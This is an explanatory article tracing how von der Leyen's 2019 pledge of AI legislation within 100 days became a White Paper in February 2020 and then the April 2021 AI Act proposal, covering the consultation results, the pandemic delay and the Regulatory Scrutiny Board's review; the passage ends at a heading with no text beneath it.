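# Von der Leyen's 2019 pledge of EU legislation on artificial intelligence within 100 days

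## What did von der Leyen promise, and what would keeping the promise have required?

On 16 July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, asked the European Parliament to elect her President of the European Commission, the EU's executive. That day she sent the members her political guidelines, the programme a candidate presents before the vote. In them she promised to put forward legislation on artificial intelligence (AI) in her first 100 days in office. Her Commission took office on 1 December 2019, so the hundredth day was 9 March 2020. By then the Commission had published a White Paper on AI for consultation, but no draft law. It proposed the law, the AI Act, on 21 April 2021.

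### The wording of the pledge

In her programme, *A Union that strives for more*, von der Leyen (2019) promised that, within 100 days of taking office, she would "put forward legislation for a coordinated European approach" to AI, dealing with its human and ethical implications. She added that this should "also look at how we can use big data" for innovations that would make societies and businesses richer. The pledge appears in the third of the programme's six chapters, "A Europe fit for the digital age".

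Von der Leyen's pledge had three parts that she could keep or break separately: the instrument (legislation), the deadline (100 days) and the subject (the human and ethical implications of AI).

A Commission President cannot make law. According to the OECD, the Commission proposes legislation, and the European Parliament and the Council (ministers from the member states' governments) adopt it. To "put forward" legislation therefore means to propose it, so von der Leyen could keep her promise whatever Parliament and the Council did next. A legislative proposal is a complete draft law, which Parliament and the Council may amend, adopt or reject. A White Paper, which may precede a proposal, sets out the Commission's policy options and asks for comments. It has no legal force, and Parliament and the Council cannot vote it into law.

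"Legislation" is the only word in the pledge that specifies a legal form. "A coordinated European approach" could mean a strategy or a White Paper as well as a bill, so quoting only that half of the sentence would make the commitment sound much weaker.

The 100 days ran from the day von der Leyen took office, and in July 2019 that date was still uncertain. The Brussels Times' *German from Ixelles elected as President of the European Commission* (2019) gave 1 November as the expected date, which would have put day 100 at 8 February 2020. The Commission started a month late, so the deadline also moved a month later.

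Von der Leyen did not define the subject of the legislation. Just before the pledge, she had written of balancing the wide use of data against high standards of privacy, security, safety and ethics, and had named the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as proof that Europe could do this. *Europe Sets Sights on AI Regulation Within 100 Days*, by the consultancy Access Partnership, gives some idea of European politicians' worries, including social scoring systems, facial recognition, and bias against people who apply for jobs, loans or places in education. The sentence on big data has a different aim, economic growth. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2019) read it as describing the same law. On that reading, the law would have had to protect people from AI and also help companies make money from data.

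In the chapter, the AI pledge is as firm as the promise of a European Green Deal, von der Leyen's climate programme, which had the same 100-day deadline. But the closing summary of the guidelines repeats the 100 days only for the Green Deal and leaves AI out. Her opening speech to the European Parliament, printed in full in the *Verbatim report of proceedings of 16 July 2019* (2024), also promises the Green Deal within 100 days and doesn't mention AI. She raised AI only when she answered the leaders of the political groups. Speaking in German, she called digitalisation the second great and urgent task after climate and said that Europe should approach AI within an ethical framework, with care and moderation, but she mentioned neither a law nor a date. In her last reply she told members that "a speech is just a speech" and referred them to the written guidelines for the details.

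The pledge exists only in writing, in a document that von der Leyen said was not an "exhaustive work programme" and that she expected to "adapt and update". That is a reason to treat the pledge as a statement of political intent, but it hardly makes the wording vague, and outside observers took it seriously. Chivot wrote in *How the Next European Commission Should Tackle AI* that the commitment had made AI a top priority for the next Commission.

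### Where the pledge came from

The Commission had been working on AI for more than a year. In April 2018 it adopted an AI strategy, which it says aims to make the EU a leading centre for AI and to keep the technology trustworthy and focused on people. That year it also appointed a High-Level Expert Group of outside advisers, who published their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019 and policy and investment recommendations that June.

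*Von der Leyen, new Commission take aim at AI legislation*, a commentary from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, treated the Ethics Guidelines as a possible preview of the promised law. The experts had defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and had derived four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, explicability) and seven requirements, including human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency and accountability. Companies did not have to follow any of them. Someone drafting a law could borrow the guidelines' terms, but would still have to decide which systems to cover, who would owe the duties, and which authority would enforce them.

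On 28 June 2019, at the G20 summit in Osaka, German Chancellor Angela Merkel said it would be "the job of the next Commission" to deliver AI regulation similar to the GDPR, according to *At G-20, Merkel Calls for Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2019), by the American privacy group EPIC. The German Federal Government's summary, *Important signals on trade, digitalisation and climate protection*, is milder. It leaves out the GDPR but still states that the EU had to draw up detailed rules to make clear that AI serves humans and to curb its risks.

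Four days after Merkel spoke, the EU's heads of state and government nominated von der Leyen, a member of Merkel's cabinet and party. Merkel's government had asked a Data Ethics Commission in 2018 to recommend rules for algorithms and AI. Meyer (2019), in *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here's What the Future May Hold*, cited the GDPR as an earlier case of German data rules influencing European ones. The commission did not deliver its report until October 2019, so the report cannot have shaped the pledge.

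Von der Leyen also needed 374 votes in the European Parliament. Many members resented the national leaders for passing over the lead candidates, or *Spitzenkandidaten*, whom the European parties had presented to voters in the May elections. The new Parliament was also more fractured than its predecessors, according to *The political reform agenda of Ursula von der Leyen* (2019), a discussion paper published that August. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2019) record 383 votes in favour, 327 against, 22 abstentions and one invalid paper in the secret ballot, which gave her nine more votes than she needed.

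There is only weak evidence that von der Leyen made the AI pledge in exchange for somebody's support, even with a margin that thin. After a hearing with her on 10 July, the Socialist group (S&D) refused to commit itself and sent her five pages of conditions. On digital matters it wanted a tax on the technology giants, a directive to protect platform workers, and a fund to cushion the effects of digitalisation on the workforce (S&D Group, 2019). The list does not include AI. Agence Europe's *Mrs von der Leyen gives herself means to gather a pro-European majority* reported that on 15 July she gave further assurances to four groups and wrote letters to the Socialists and to the liberal group Renew Europe. The next day Renew's leader, Dacian Cioloș, told the chamber that the talks had rested on a common platform of the pro-European groups. AI may have entered the programme through those talks,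 but none of the group leaders who spoke in the debate, including Cioloș, named it as something they had asked for or won.

It is unclear who wrote the sentence, because the guidelines carry only von der Leyen's name. In the introduction she credited her discussions with the political groups and the strategic agenda that national leaders had adopted for 2019 to 2024. Beyond that there are only hints. Eurosmart, an association of digital security companies, observed in *The new chief of the European Commission’s Digital agenda* that her proposals were in line with a recent recommendation from DG Connect, the Commission's digital department. A Politico article, reposted in Leonhard's *The European Commission takes aim at AI*, described her as joining national governments and EU digital officials who already wanted hard rules soon. She had little time to develop a policy of her own, since only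 two weeks passed between her nomination and the vote.

Von der Leyen or her team most likely took up an idea that Commission officials had prepared and Merkel had just backed in public. This is an inference from timing and resemblance, not something proved by any document quoted here. The deadline is harder to trace. Merkel's reported remarks contain no date, and the Socialists had not asked for an AI law. Von der Leyen set the same 100-day deadline for her promises on minimum wages and pay transparency, so it looks more like a standard deadline in her programme than an estimate of how long an AI bill would take.

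### What had to fit into 100 days

Before proposing a major law, the Commission normally follows a series of steps set out in its own Better Regulation rules. It introduced the current form of these rules in 2015 and refined them in 2017.

Officials begin with an inception impact assessment, a short paper on the problem and the possible responses, and the public has four weeks to comment on it. A twelve-week public consultation follows, according to the OECD. In its 2019 review of the policy, the European Commission listed the twelve weeks as a commitment for all new proposals.

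Officials must also write the full impact assessment. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on Impact Assessment*, in the version online in June 2017, they had to link the problem and its causes to the objectives and a range of options, and show whom each option would affect and how. The draft assessment then goes to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal but independent panel with three members from outside the EU institutions. The Commission wrote in 2017 that each assessment would "in principle need a positive opinion" from the Board before the initiative could proceed. Other Commission departments then comment on the draft law (the "inter-service consultation"), and the Commissioners adopt it together.

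Only the two rounds of public comment have a fixed length, four weeks for one and twelve for the other, or 112 days in total. If the Commission had published its inception paper on the day it took office, 1 December 2019, the consultation would have closed on 21 March 2020, twelve days after the deadline. Officials would still have had to read the replies, finish the assessment, satisfy the Board and agree the text with their colleagues. For a technology that affects medicine, policing, employment and product safety, that would have taken months more.

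European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, questioned the timetable within a week of the vote. Its *Von der Leyen* (2019), published on 22 July, called it "difficult to foresee" how the Commission could fit its internal preparations, a public consultation and the inter-service consultation into the time available, even with the expert group's work to build on. EDRi did not oppose regulation and welcomed much of the digital programme, but it doubted that such a schedule could produce a "meaningful and future-proof" law.

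One way to still meet the date would have been to start before von der Leyen took office on 1 December, 138 days after her election. If the outgoing Commission under Jean-Claude Juncker had opened the process by 11 August, both rounds of comment would have been over when she arrived, leaving the full 100 days for the assessment, the Board and the drafting. That would have been tight but conceivable. However, the outgoing Commission would have had to consult the public on its successor's policy in the middle of August, before anyone knew which new Commissioner would be responsible.

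The Commission could also have set its own rules aside. The treaties prescribe neither the twelve weeks nor the Board's approval, and the words "in principle" left room for exceptions. But the Commission would then have proposed a bill on a contested subject without published evidence for its choices, and Parliament, the governments and industry could all have held that against it. For her plan to raise the EU's 2030 climate target, von der Leyen promised social, economic and environmental impact assessments and allowed herself until 2021, but she did not mention an impact assessment for AI.

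The Commission could also have proposed something small. The pledge did not specify the scope of the legislation, so a short bill on a single practice, or a few amendments to existing product safety law, might have satisfied the wording on time. Such a proposal would not have fit well with "a coordinated European approach", and it would have fallen far short of the equivalent of the GDPR that Merkel had asked for.

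## How did the promised legislation become a White Paper?

On 10 September 2019, eight weeks after the vote, von der Leyen presented her team of Commissioners and gave each a mission letter setting out their tasks. The letters split the AI pledge in two. The deadline went to Margrethe Vestager, the Danish competition commissioner whom von der Leyen had also chosen to lead digital policy. Her instruction for the first 100 days, as quoted in *The European AI policy*, an event page by the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, was to "coordinate the work on a European approach" to AI and its human and ethical implications, with no mention of legislation.

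Legislation was instead part of the task given to Didier Reynders, the Belgian candidate for justice. *Von der Leyen’s tasks for the new EU Commission* (2019), a review of the letters by the German think tank Centre for European Policy, notes in a footnote that he was to contribute to "legislation on a coordinated approach" to the same implications. The final version, von der Leyen's *Mission letter* (2019) of 1 December, sets the same task but gives no date for it. The deadline was in Vestager's task, which did not include a law. The candidate for the internal market, who would run DG Connect, was to "lead the work on a coordinated European approach", according to Alzheimer Europe's *Thierry Breton has been confirmed by MEPs as the European Commissioner-designate*, again with no mention of a law on AI.

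The letters may have been loosely drafted. Von der Leyen had herself used the phrase "a coordinated European approach" in July, and a bill would have been one way to deliver it. But read literally, the letters gave no Commissioner the job of producing an AI bill in 100 days.

### What the candidates told Parliament

Before the European Parliament approves a new Commission, its committees question each candidate, first in writing and then in person. In *Europe Fit for Digital Age Ambitions*, a published text of her written answers, Vestager said she intended to put forward "proposals developing the European approach for Artificial Intelligence" in the first 100 days. In Brussels, "proposals" can mean either draft laws or ideas. Two paragraphs later, she wrote that because the subject was complex, it would require "a wide and thorough consultation of all stakeholders", including those testing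 the expert group's ethics guidelines. She used almost the same sentence about the Digital Services Act, a planned law on online platforms that had no 100-day deadline. She did not explain how the consultation would fit in before March. Agence Europe's report on the answers, *Margrethe Vestager wants to put people at heart of her political action*, called the platform act "legislative" and the AI plan an "approach".

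At Vestager's hearing on 8 October, members of Parliament still assumed a law was coming. According to the communications firm Edelman, they asked whether legislation within 100 days was over-ambitious and could hamper innovation. "We are in a hurry", she replied, and she promised to avoid overregulation by listening closely to the people affected. Science|Business' *Vestager promises Europe will go its own way on artificial intelligence rules* (2019) quotes her as wanting feedback from "many, many businesses" and saying "you have to act fast". She did not correct the members' assumption or commit to a bill in either account. The Atlantic Council commentary from that autumn called the first 100 days "the litmus test" of whether she and von der Leyen would produce legislation.

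Later in October, Agence Europe's *‘von der Leyen’ Commission's major projects* concluded that the hearings had revealed little about the substance of the AI initiative, which bore out rumours that it would be "relatively hollow". The news agency had seen a DG Connect document describing an action plan that prioritised more investment in research, key infrastructure, and measures the EU had already agreed with national governments. Liability, the transparency of algorithms and facial recognition had come up only vaguely. Work on the Digital Services Act was further along, and a DG Connect official had publicly explained which companies it might cover and which duties it might impose, but even that law was not due until the second half of 2020.

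On 10 October Parliament rejected France's first candidate for the internal market, Sylvie Goulard. Thierry Breton, a former finance minister and head of the technology company Atos, replaced her. At his hearing on 14 November he lowered expectations further than Vestager had. According to Agence Europe's *After a successful hearing, Thierry Breton receives strong support from European Parliament*, he said the 100-day initiative would serve mainly to establish "guidelines on ethical aspects" and that he would not push to settle the matter too quickly. The expert group had published ethics guidelines seven months earlier, so the initiative he described would hardly have added anything. Edelman reported that he also told the members, "I won't be the voice of regulation on AI". He wanted to be "the commissioner of data" and would leave regulation to the Commissioners as a group.

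### From "legislation" to "strategy"

Five days after Breton's hearing, Vestager attended a closed workshop at the think tank Bruegel with academics, journalists, business people and campaigners. Bruegel's *A European approach to Artificial Intelligence* described her task as preparing "an AI strategy". Bruegel planned a second workshop for 21 January, where she would present preliminary findings and an early draft of a white paper before a discussion with company executives.

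When Parliament approved the whole Commission on 27 November, by 461 votes to 157, ITPro's *European Commission's new president pledges action on AI* still reported that von der Leyen would put forward GDPR-style legislation in her first 100 days. But by 19 December, day 19 of the new Commission, the European consumer organisation BEUC knew of a different plan. Its letter to Vestager, Breton and Reynders, *The EU’s approach to regulating artificial intelligence* (2019), opens with the "upcoming White paper" that BEUC understood the Commission to be preparing, and recalls in the same sentence that von der Leyen had promised legislation. BEUC argued that ethical guidance was not enough and asked for "a solid legal framework" with enforceable rights for consumers, but it did not complain about the change from legislation to a White Paper.

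Shortly before the White Paper appeared, Maenpaa's *#EUinTwo*, a commentary for the consultancy FleishmanHillard, described how policymakers had moved from "legislation" to a "legislative initiative" and then to a non-legislative White Paper. Others also softened the promise. A Danish minister's letter to Vestager, in the Danish parliament's files, welcomes the aim of delivering "a European approach" within 100 days. Agence Europe quoted von der Leyen's pledge in October 2019 as a promise of "a legislative proposal", but in February 2020 its *Commission is finalising its proposals on artificial intelligence and data* described it as a promise to present "a strategy".

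The Commission made the new timetable official on 29 January 2020, when it adopted its work programme for the year. *Annex I* to the programme lists a "non-legislative" White Paper on AI for the first quarter and a legislative follow-up, with an impact assessment, for the fourth. The follow-up was to cover safety, liability, fundamental rights and data. All these details were indicative, according to a footnote. Lawyers at DLA Piper wrote on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, that the White Paper "falls short" of the announced binding legislation within 100 days.

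### The White Paper of 19 February 2020

The Commission published the White Paper on day 81, together with a data strategy and a report on safety and liability. The Commission's press release, *Shaping Europe's digital future* (2020), presented the AI part as "policy options".

On the first page of its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the European Commission wrote that von der Leyen had "announced in her political Guidelines a coordinated European approach" on the human and ethical implications of AI. In July 2019, she had promised to "put forward legislation for" that approach within 100 days. The Commission omitted both the promise of legislation and the deadline. Anyone who knew the pledge only from this page would have thought that the White Paper fulfilled it.

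The Commission was also cautious about whether a law would follow. After reviewing gaps in existing rules, it concluded that "a new legislation specifically on AI may be needed", in addition to possible changes to current laws. This was weaker than its work programme of three weeks earlier, which had scheduled legislation, although that legislation could also have consisted of amendments to existing laws. The Commission was firmer in other passages, where it wrote that a "clear European regulatory framework" would build trust and that this was in line with von der Leyen's guidelines, and outlined binding requirements for high-risk AI.

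Von der Leyen sounded more certain than the document. In *Press remarks by President von der Leyen on the Commission's new strategy* (2020), she said that high-risk AI would "have to be tested and certified" before it reached the EU market, as cars, cosmetics and toys are. She did not mention her promise of legislation or the 100 days.

### Why the instrument changed

The best-supported explanation is that the Commission did not have enough time. Its normal procedure would have overrun the deadline, and von der Leyen told her Commissioners to follow that procedure. In the same letter that gave Reynders his part in AI legislation, she required proposals to be "evidence based, widely consulted upon" and to undergo an impact assessment reviewed by the Regulatory Scrutiny Board. The work programme fits this account, since it lists an impact assessment for the legislative follow-up but not for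 the White Paper. AIhub's *European Commission releases white paper on artificial intelligence* (2020) likewise attributed the lack of detailed rules to the Commission's need for more time to examine the issues.

The Commission did not always insist on an impact assessment, however. The annex lists the European Climate Law, without an impact assessment, as a legislative proposal for the first quarter of 2020, and the Commission proposed it on 4 March, day 95. That law centred on a single target, climate neutrality by 2050, which von der Leyen had already announced. An AI law left far more to decide, starting with what counted as AI. Skipping the assessment would have saved some time, but officials would still have had to make those choices.

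Maenpaa's second explanation, which may be only a partial one, is that the timetable surprised industry, Commission departments and "even newly designated Commissioners". The commentary names none of them, but the Commission's existing plans make the surprise believable. According to Agence Europe's *Ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*, the outgoing Commission had given itself a year from April 2019 to see whether companies followed the expert group's principles or whether regulation was necessary. That year would end a month after von der Leyen's deadline. More than 350 organisations tested the experts' checklist in the second half of 2019, and the group did not expect to finish revising its guidelines until June 2020. Eurosmart had linked her plans to a recommendation from DG Connect, so some officials probably did want a law, but the March deadline could still have surprised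 them.

There is less evidence that a disagreement over substance stopped a bill, though important questions were still open. A leaked December draft of the White Paper favoured binding requirements for high-risk uses, targeted changes to safety and liability law, and new enforcement arrangements. It also discussed a voluntary label and special duties for public authorities, possibly with a temporary moratorium on facial recognition. Vestager and Breton spoke to parliamentary committees on 27 and 28 January, as Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton give a taste of their plans* describes. Vestager said that the White Paper was not finished. When a Green member asked how the Commission would decide which applications were high-risk, she admitted: "We don't have an answer yet". Without one, officials could not have drafted the scope of a law that depended on that category.

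Vestager and Breton differed in emphasis. She had stressed speed, while he had said he was in no rush. On 10 February he told Parliament that he wanted to create confidence in AI without over-regulating it, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament weighs in on future White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. But none of these accounts mentions a draft law that one Commissioner supported and another blocked.

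The order of events also suggests that a dispute was not the original cause. Von der Leyen had separated the deadline from the legislation by 10 September, before the hearings, the leaked draft and Breton's candidacy. EDRi had already pointed out the shortage of time in July. Most likely, von der Leyen's team saw early on that a bill could not be ready, and unresolved questions of substance made the shortage of time worse. No public statement by von der Leyen or the Commission quoted here confirms this.

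### Verdicts at the time

The Commission published an account of the 100 days on 6 March 2020, day 97. It said that its digital strategy "sets the path" for trustworthy AI, "with proposals to come by the end of the year", and listed new rules on AI among the next steps. It did not make clear that von der Leyen had promised these rules within the 100 days. In the account, she spoke of "a good start", a phrase she repeated at a press conference on 9 March, the day of the deadline. The Brussels Times' *European Commission* reported that by then the coronavirus and a dispute with Turkey over migration had become pressing priorities.

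The Commission also stated, in a text on its digital policy reproduced by openresearch.amsterdam, that von der Leyen had "kick-started the debate on ethical Artificial Intelligence" during her first 100 days. Wahl (2020) used nearly the same words in *Commission*, an April article for the legal journal eucrim. The statement is accurate, because a White Paper does start a debate, but it makes her original promise of a law harder to recognise.

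The sharpest criticism came on the day of publication from AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril's *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule* added in its headline that the Commission "forgets regulation". This is a little unfair, since the article itself describes the planned risk categories and testing centres. Kayser-Bril objected mainly to the Commission's attitude. In his view, it wanted regulation only so that Europeans would trust AI and use more of it, and did not seriously consider that some systems might be dangerous enough to restrict or ban.

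Lawyers were mostly neutral on whether von der Leyen had kept her pledge. Inside Global Tech's *AI update European Commission presents strategies for data and AI* (2020), from the law firm Covington, noted that the papers followed her commitment to legislative proposals and did not contain a comprehensive legal framework. Hunton's *European Commission publishes plans for regulation of AI* also presented the White Paper as a follow-up to her announcement. DLA Piper came closest to a judgement with the phrase "falls short".

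*It's Feast or Famine With the EU's New Trio of Digital Strategy Docs*, in CPO Magazine, welcomed the Commission's decision not to rush into draft laws: "Better vague proposals now, than disastrous consequences later." It called the 100-day target "hugely optimistic" and apparently "entirely arbitrary". It compared the pledge to the reform of the ePrivacy rules on electronic communications, which was supposed to be ready at the same time as the GDPR but was still stuck in the Council three years later. The comparison is weak because the ePrivacy reform stalled after the Commission had proposed it, and von der Leyen had promised only to make a proposal. The article's stronger point is that a hasty bill could have done damage, which is a good reason both to miss the deadline and not to have set it.

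### The other 100-day pledges

In the 2019 guidelines, von der Leyen promised action within 100 days on four subjects, including AI. By the deadline, the Commission had produced something on all four but had proposed a law for only one.

| Pledge | What the Commission did within 100 days | When it proposed the law |
|---|---|---|
| European Green Deal, including a Climate Law | Green Deal strategy, 11 December 2019 (day 11) | 4 March 2020 (day 95) |
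| Legislation on AI | White Paper, 19 February 2020 (day 81) | 21 April 2021 (day 508) |
| Legal instrument for fair minimum wages | First consultation of employers and unions, 14 January 2020 (day 45) | 28 October 2020 (day 333) |
| Binding measures on pay transparency | Gender equality strategy, 5 March 2020 (day 96) | 4 March 2021 (day 460) |

The closest parallel to AI is pay transparency, for which the Commission's work programme also planned a non-legislative strategy in the first quarter of 2020 and a law with an impact assessment in the fourth. Both laws slipped into the spring of 2021. A 100-day deadline was also unrealistic for minimum wages, because the EU treaty requires the Commission to consult employers and unions twice before it proposes social legislation. The delay on AI was the longest of the three, but not unusual. Von der Leyen met the deadline in full only for the Green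 Deal, the one 100-day promise she had repeated at the end of her guidelines.

She made another set of 100-day promises in July 2024, before Parliament elected her to a second term. They included a Clean Industrial Deal, a White Paper on European defence, a "vision" for agriculture and food, an action plan on hospital cybersecurity, and an initiative to give AI start-ups access to supercomputers. None of these was a draft law. Her second Commission took office on 1 December 2024, so its hundredth day was 10 March 2025. The EU's supercomputing body chose the first seven sites for the AI initiative in December. The Commission presented the hospital plan on 15 January, the agricultural vision on 19 February and the industrial deal on 26 February. It presented the defence White Paper on 19 March, nine days late.

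## What happened between the White Paper and the April 2021 proposal?

The Commission opened a public consultation on the White Paper on 19 February 2020, the day it published the paper, and closed it on 14 June. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the study that accompanied the draft law, also dates the start of the impact assessment process to 19 February. This was day 81, and EDRi had doubted that the Commission could finish the process by day 100. The Commission used the replies to the White Paper as its main public consultation on the law.

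### What the consultation found

The online questionnaire received 1,215 contributions. Citizens sent 406 of them, companies and business associations 352, civil society groups and trade unions 160, academic and research institutions 152, public authorities 73, and others 72. More than 50 other respondents sent only a position paper, so the Commission sometimes gives a total of over 1,250.

When the Commission asked how to deal with the risks of AI, 42% of respondents favoured a new regulatory framework, 33% preferred to adapt existing laws, and only 3% thought current law sufficient. Another 18% had some other opinion and 4% had none. Asked whether any new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk AI, 42.5% agreed and 30.6% doubted it. Businesses were more likely to agree (54.6%).

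The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the introduction to the 2021 proposal, describes respondents as "largely supportive of regulatory intervention". That is fair if it counts both those who wanted a new law and those who wanted to amend existing ones. But the Commission proposed a new law whose main duties apply only to high-risk AI, and neither a new law nor the limit to high-risk AI had majority support. Respondents agreed much more about the duties themselves. Each of the compulsory requirements suggested for high-risk AI, such as human oversight and good training data, had the support of between 83% and 91%. Because respondents chose to take part, the figures show what interested people and organisations wanted and are a poor guide to European public opinion.

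The weak point was the definition of high risk. Vestager had admitted in January that the Commission had no answer yet, and the consultation did not produce one. Only 449 respondents gave a view on the White Paper's definition, and 59% of them supported it. Some who added comments found it unclear, and others wanted the Commission to list particular applications instead of whole sectors.

The Commission published the results on 17 July. In the White Paper, it had written that new legislation "may be needed". It now wrote that "a regulatory proposal will be presented" after a detailed impact assessment. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, places the Commission's shift from soft law to legislation in 2021. The July statement suggests that the Commission decided to legislate earlier, and that the open question was what kind of law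 to write.

### The new date

The timetable had already changed. Agence Europe's *European Commission delays many initiatives because of COVID-19* (2020) reported that the Commission's Secretariat-General was reviewing the year's work programme in mid-April 2020 because of the pandemic. In a leaked Commission draft from that month, officials commented on each planned initiative and wrote that the AI law "could be possibly postponed to Q1 2021, but preferably not later".

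Their comments also show that the "follow-up to the White Paper" covered several separate projects. DG Connect was preparing a general law on AI, and the same entry included new liability rules and revisions of the EU's laws on machinery and general product safety. Officials thought these, too, could wait until 2021. The Commission eventually proposed the new machinery rules on the same day as the general law, and planned the liability rules for the end of 2021 or early 2022.

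On 27 May, the European Commission's *Adjusted Commission Work Programme 2020* (2020) officially moved the AI follow-up from the fourth quarter of 2020 to the first quarter of 2021. Von der Leyen's State of the Union speech to Parliament that September therefore cannot have caused the delay. She did use the speech to argue for regulation, praising AI's promise in farming, medicine and driving before adding, "But this world also needs rules". That line appears in the slides of *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a later presentation of the draft law. The European Commission's brochure for the occasion, *State of the Union 2020* (2020), lists the White Paper, published on day 81, as one of two "specific strategies", the other being on data.

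The Commission blamed the pandemic for the postponement. In its adjusted programme, it explained that it was delaying some initiatives so that they could be "well prepared and consulted on". In October, in its programme for 2021, it collectively described them as "postponed due to the pandemic". It also repeated its plan to legislate on AI, according to DevelopmentAid's *2021 Commission work programme*, a repost of the Commission's announcement.

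The pandemic is a believable reason for the delay, but it does not explain why the AI law was delayed when other digital laws were not. In the April draft, officials had written that the Digital Services Act could also slip to early 2021 without much harm. But in May the Commission kept the act on its original schedule, among the initiatives it considered essential or helpful to the recovery, and it proposed the act on 15 December 2020. Work on the act had been further along than work on the AI law since 2019. The pandemic forced the Commission to postpone some initiatives, and it judged that the AI law was one of those that could wait.

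### Choosing between the options

On 23 July 2020 the Commission published its inception impact assessment, five weeks after the public consultation had closed. Such an assessment normally comes before the consultation. The Commission accepted comments on the assessment until 10 September, allowing seven weeks instead of the usual four, and received more than 130.

Officials spent the rest of the summer and autumn collecting evidence. They held five closed webinars with experts, on subjects including the requirements for high-risk AI, technical standards and biometric identification, and they commissioned an outside study of the risks and the costs of compliance. The options they compared in the final assessment ran from light to heavy:

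- a law creating a voluntary label, which companies could choose to apply for;
- separate rules for particular sectors or problems;
- one general law with binding requirements for high-risk AI only;
- the same general law, with voluntary codes of conduct for all other AI;
- one general law with binding requirements for all AI, whatever the risk.

The sectoral option was closest to the preference of a third of respondents, who wanted to adapt existing legislation. The Commission chose the general law with codes of conduct. It argued that binding duties would then apply only to systems likely to endanger people's safety or rights, which would keep costs down for everyone else. The choice also made the definition of "high-risk" the most important part of the law, because it determined whether a company would face the full set of duties or almost none.

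### What governments and Parliament asked for

At a special meeting on 1 and 2 October 2020, the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet, called for a clear determination of which AI applications should count as high-risk. In conclusions dated 21 October, the presidency of the Council, the ministers' body, asked the EU to address the opacity, complexity and bias of some AI systems so that authorities could enforce fundamental rights.

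In the memorandum, the Commission counted the European Council among those that had "repeatedly expressed calls for legislative action". This is a generous reading, because some of the statements the Commission cited asked only for urgency or for a review of existing laws. According to Madiega's summary, the Council wanted concrete proposals in 2020 that took existing legislation into account and followed a risk-based, proportionate and, "if necessary", regulatory approach. Governments were asking the Commission to act, but they had left room for a light law or for changes to existing EU laws.

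On 20 October 2020, the European Parliament adopted resolutions on the ethics of AI, civil liability and intellectual property. In the ethics resolution, it recommended that the Commission propose a law and attached a complete draft regulation. It distinguished high-risk AI from the rest, as the White Paper had, and classed recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. In the liability resolution, it asked for harmonised rules on compensation claims and for operators of high-risk systems to be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault.

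Parliament cannot normally introduce a bill itself, but under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a majority of all its members can ask the Commission to propose one. The Commission may refuse if it gives reasons. In her 2019 guidelines, von der Leyen had promised to answer such resolutions with a legislative act, so long as it respected proportionality, subsidiarity (the rule that the EU should act only where member states cannot do the job well enough alone) and the principles of better law-making. This promise also applied to resolutions on AI but, unlike her separate 100-day pledge, had no deadline.

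In its 2021 memorandum, the European Commission wrote that the proposal "takes into account" Parliament's ethics resolution "in accordance with" von der Leyen's commitment on Article 225. As a matter of form, the Commission had kept this promise six months after the vote, because Parliament had asked for a law and received a proposal for one. But the resolution can hardly have prompted the bill, which the Commission had put in its work programme nine months before the vote. The Commission also rejected Parliament's compulsory requirements on accessibility and on social and environmental well-being, and left those subjects to voluntary codes. It had not yet made a proposal on liability, which Parliament had also requested.

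### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board says no

DG Connect submitted its draft impact assessment to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board on 18 November 2020. The Board discussed it with officials on 16 December and issued a negative opinion two days later. Under the working methods von der Leyen set on her first day in office, a department that receives a negative opinion must revise and resubmit its assessment before the initiative can proceed, as the European Commission explains in a report on the Board's work.

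The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains both of the Board's verdicts in full. In the first, the Board found three serious shortcomings. The draft did not explain how the AI law would work alongside the planned liability rules. It described the legal form of each option but not its precise content, left out some alternatives, and gave no reasons for discarding others. It also did not show the size of the costs for the regulated systems, or whether those costs might keep small firms out of the market.

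In its more detailed requests, the Board asked for a firm justification for the four proposed bans and a clear, substantiated definition and list of high-risk systems. Ten months after the White Paper, the Commission had a list of high-risk uses but had not yet explained to the Board how it had arrived at it. The Board also asked how anyone could reliably identify a high risk in systems that are complex, unpredictable and keep changing. It told officials to make better use of the consultation, including the views of small businesses and relevant opinions held by only a minority of respondents.

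Officials rewrote much of the assessment over the next two months. For each option, they set out the requirements, the enforcement system and the alternatives they had rejected. They described a method for deciding which uses were high-risk, based on how severe and how likely the harm would be. They applied this method to a larger pool of candidates, including 132 use cases collected by the International Organization for Standardization, and published the results in a new annex. They also compared the costs with those of other regulation, and explained that the AI law was meant to prevent harm while the liability rules would compensate people who had been harmed.

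DG Connect resubmitted the assessment in late February 2021, and the Board gave a positive opinion on 21 March, according to the memorandum. The Board noted "substantial changes and significant improvements" but was still unhappy about the costs. The new assessment put the one-off cost to a business of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 per application, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance, and the Board found that officials had neither justified these figures nor given their sources. Despite its positive opinion, it told them to do both before they sent the draft law to other departments. In response, officials added an explanation of the method and of where their figures differed from the outside study.

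### Where the extra months went

The Commission first planned to propose the law by the end of 2020. In May 2020, citing the pandemic, it moved the deadline back 90 days, to the end of March 2021. It published the proposal in April 2021, 111 days after the original deadline.

The Board's negative opinion probably explains the other 21 days, although the Commission did not say so in these documents. Ninety-three days passed between the two opinions. After the second, the Commission needed only a month to consult its departments and adopt the proposal. If the Board had approved the first draft in December and the last steps had gone equally fast, the proposal would have been ready in January, well within the new target. This is an estimate, because the last steps might have taken longer with the weaker text.

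The Commission does not attribute any of the delay to political disagreement in its papers. It would be unlikely to report a dispute between Commissioners in an official account, but the recorded steps are enough to explain the dates.

### 21 April 2021

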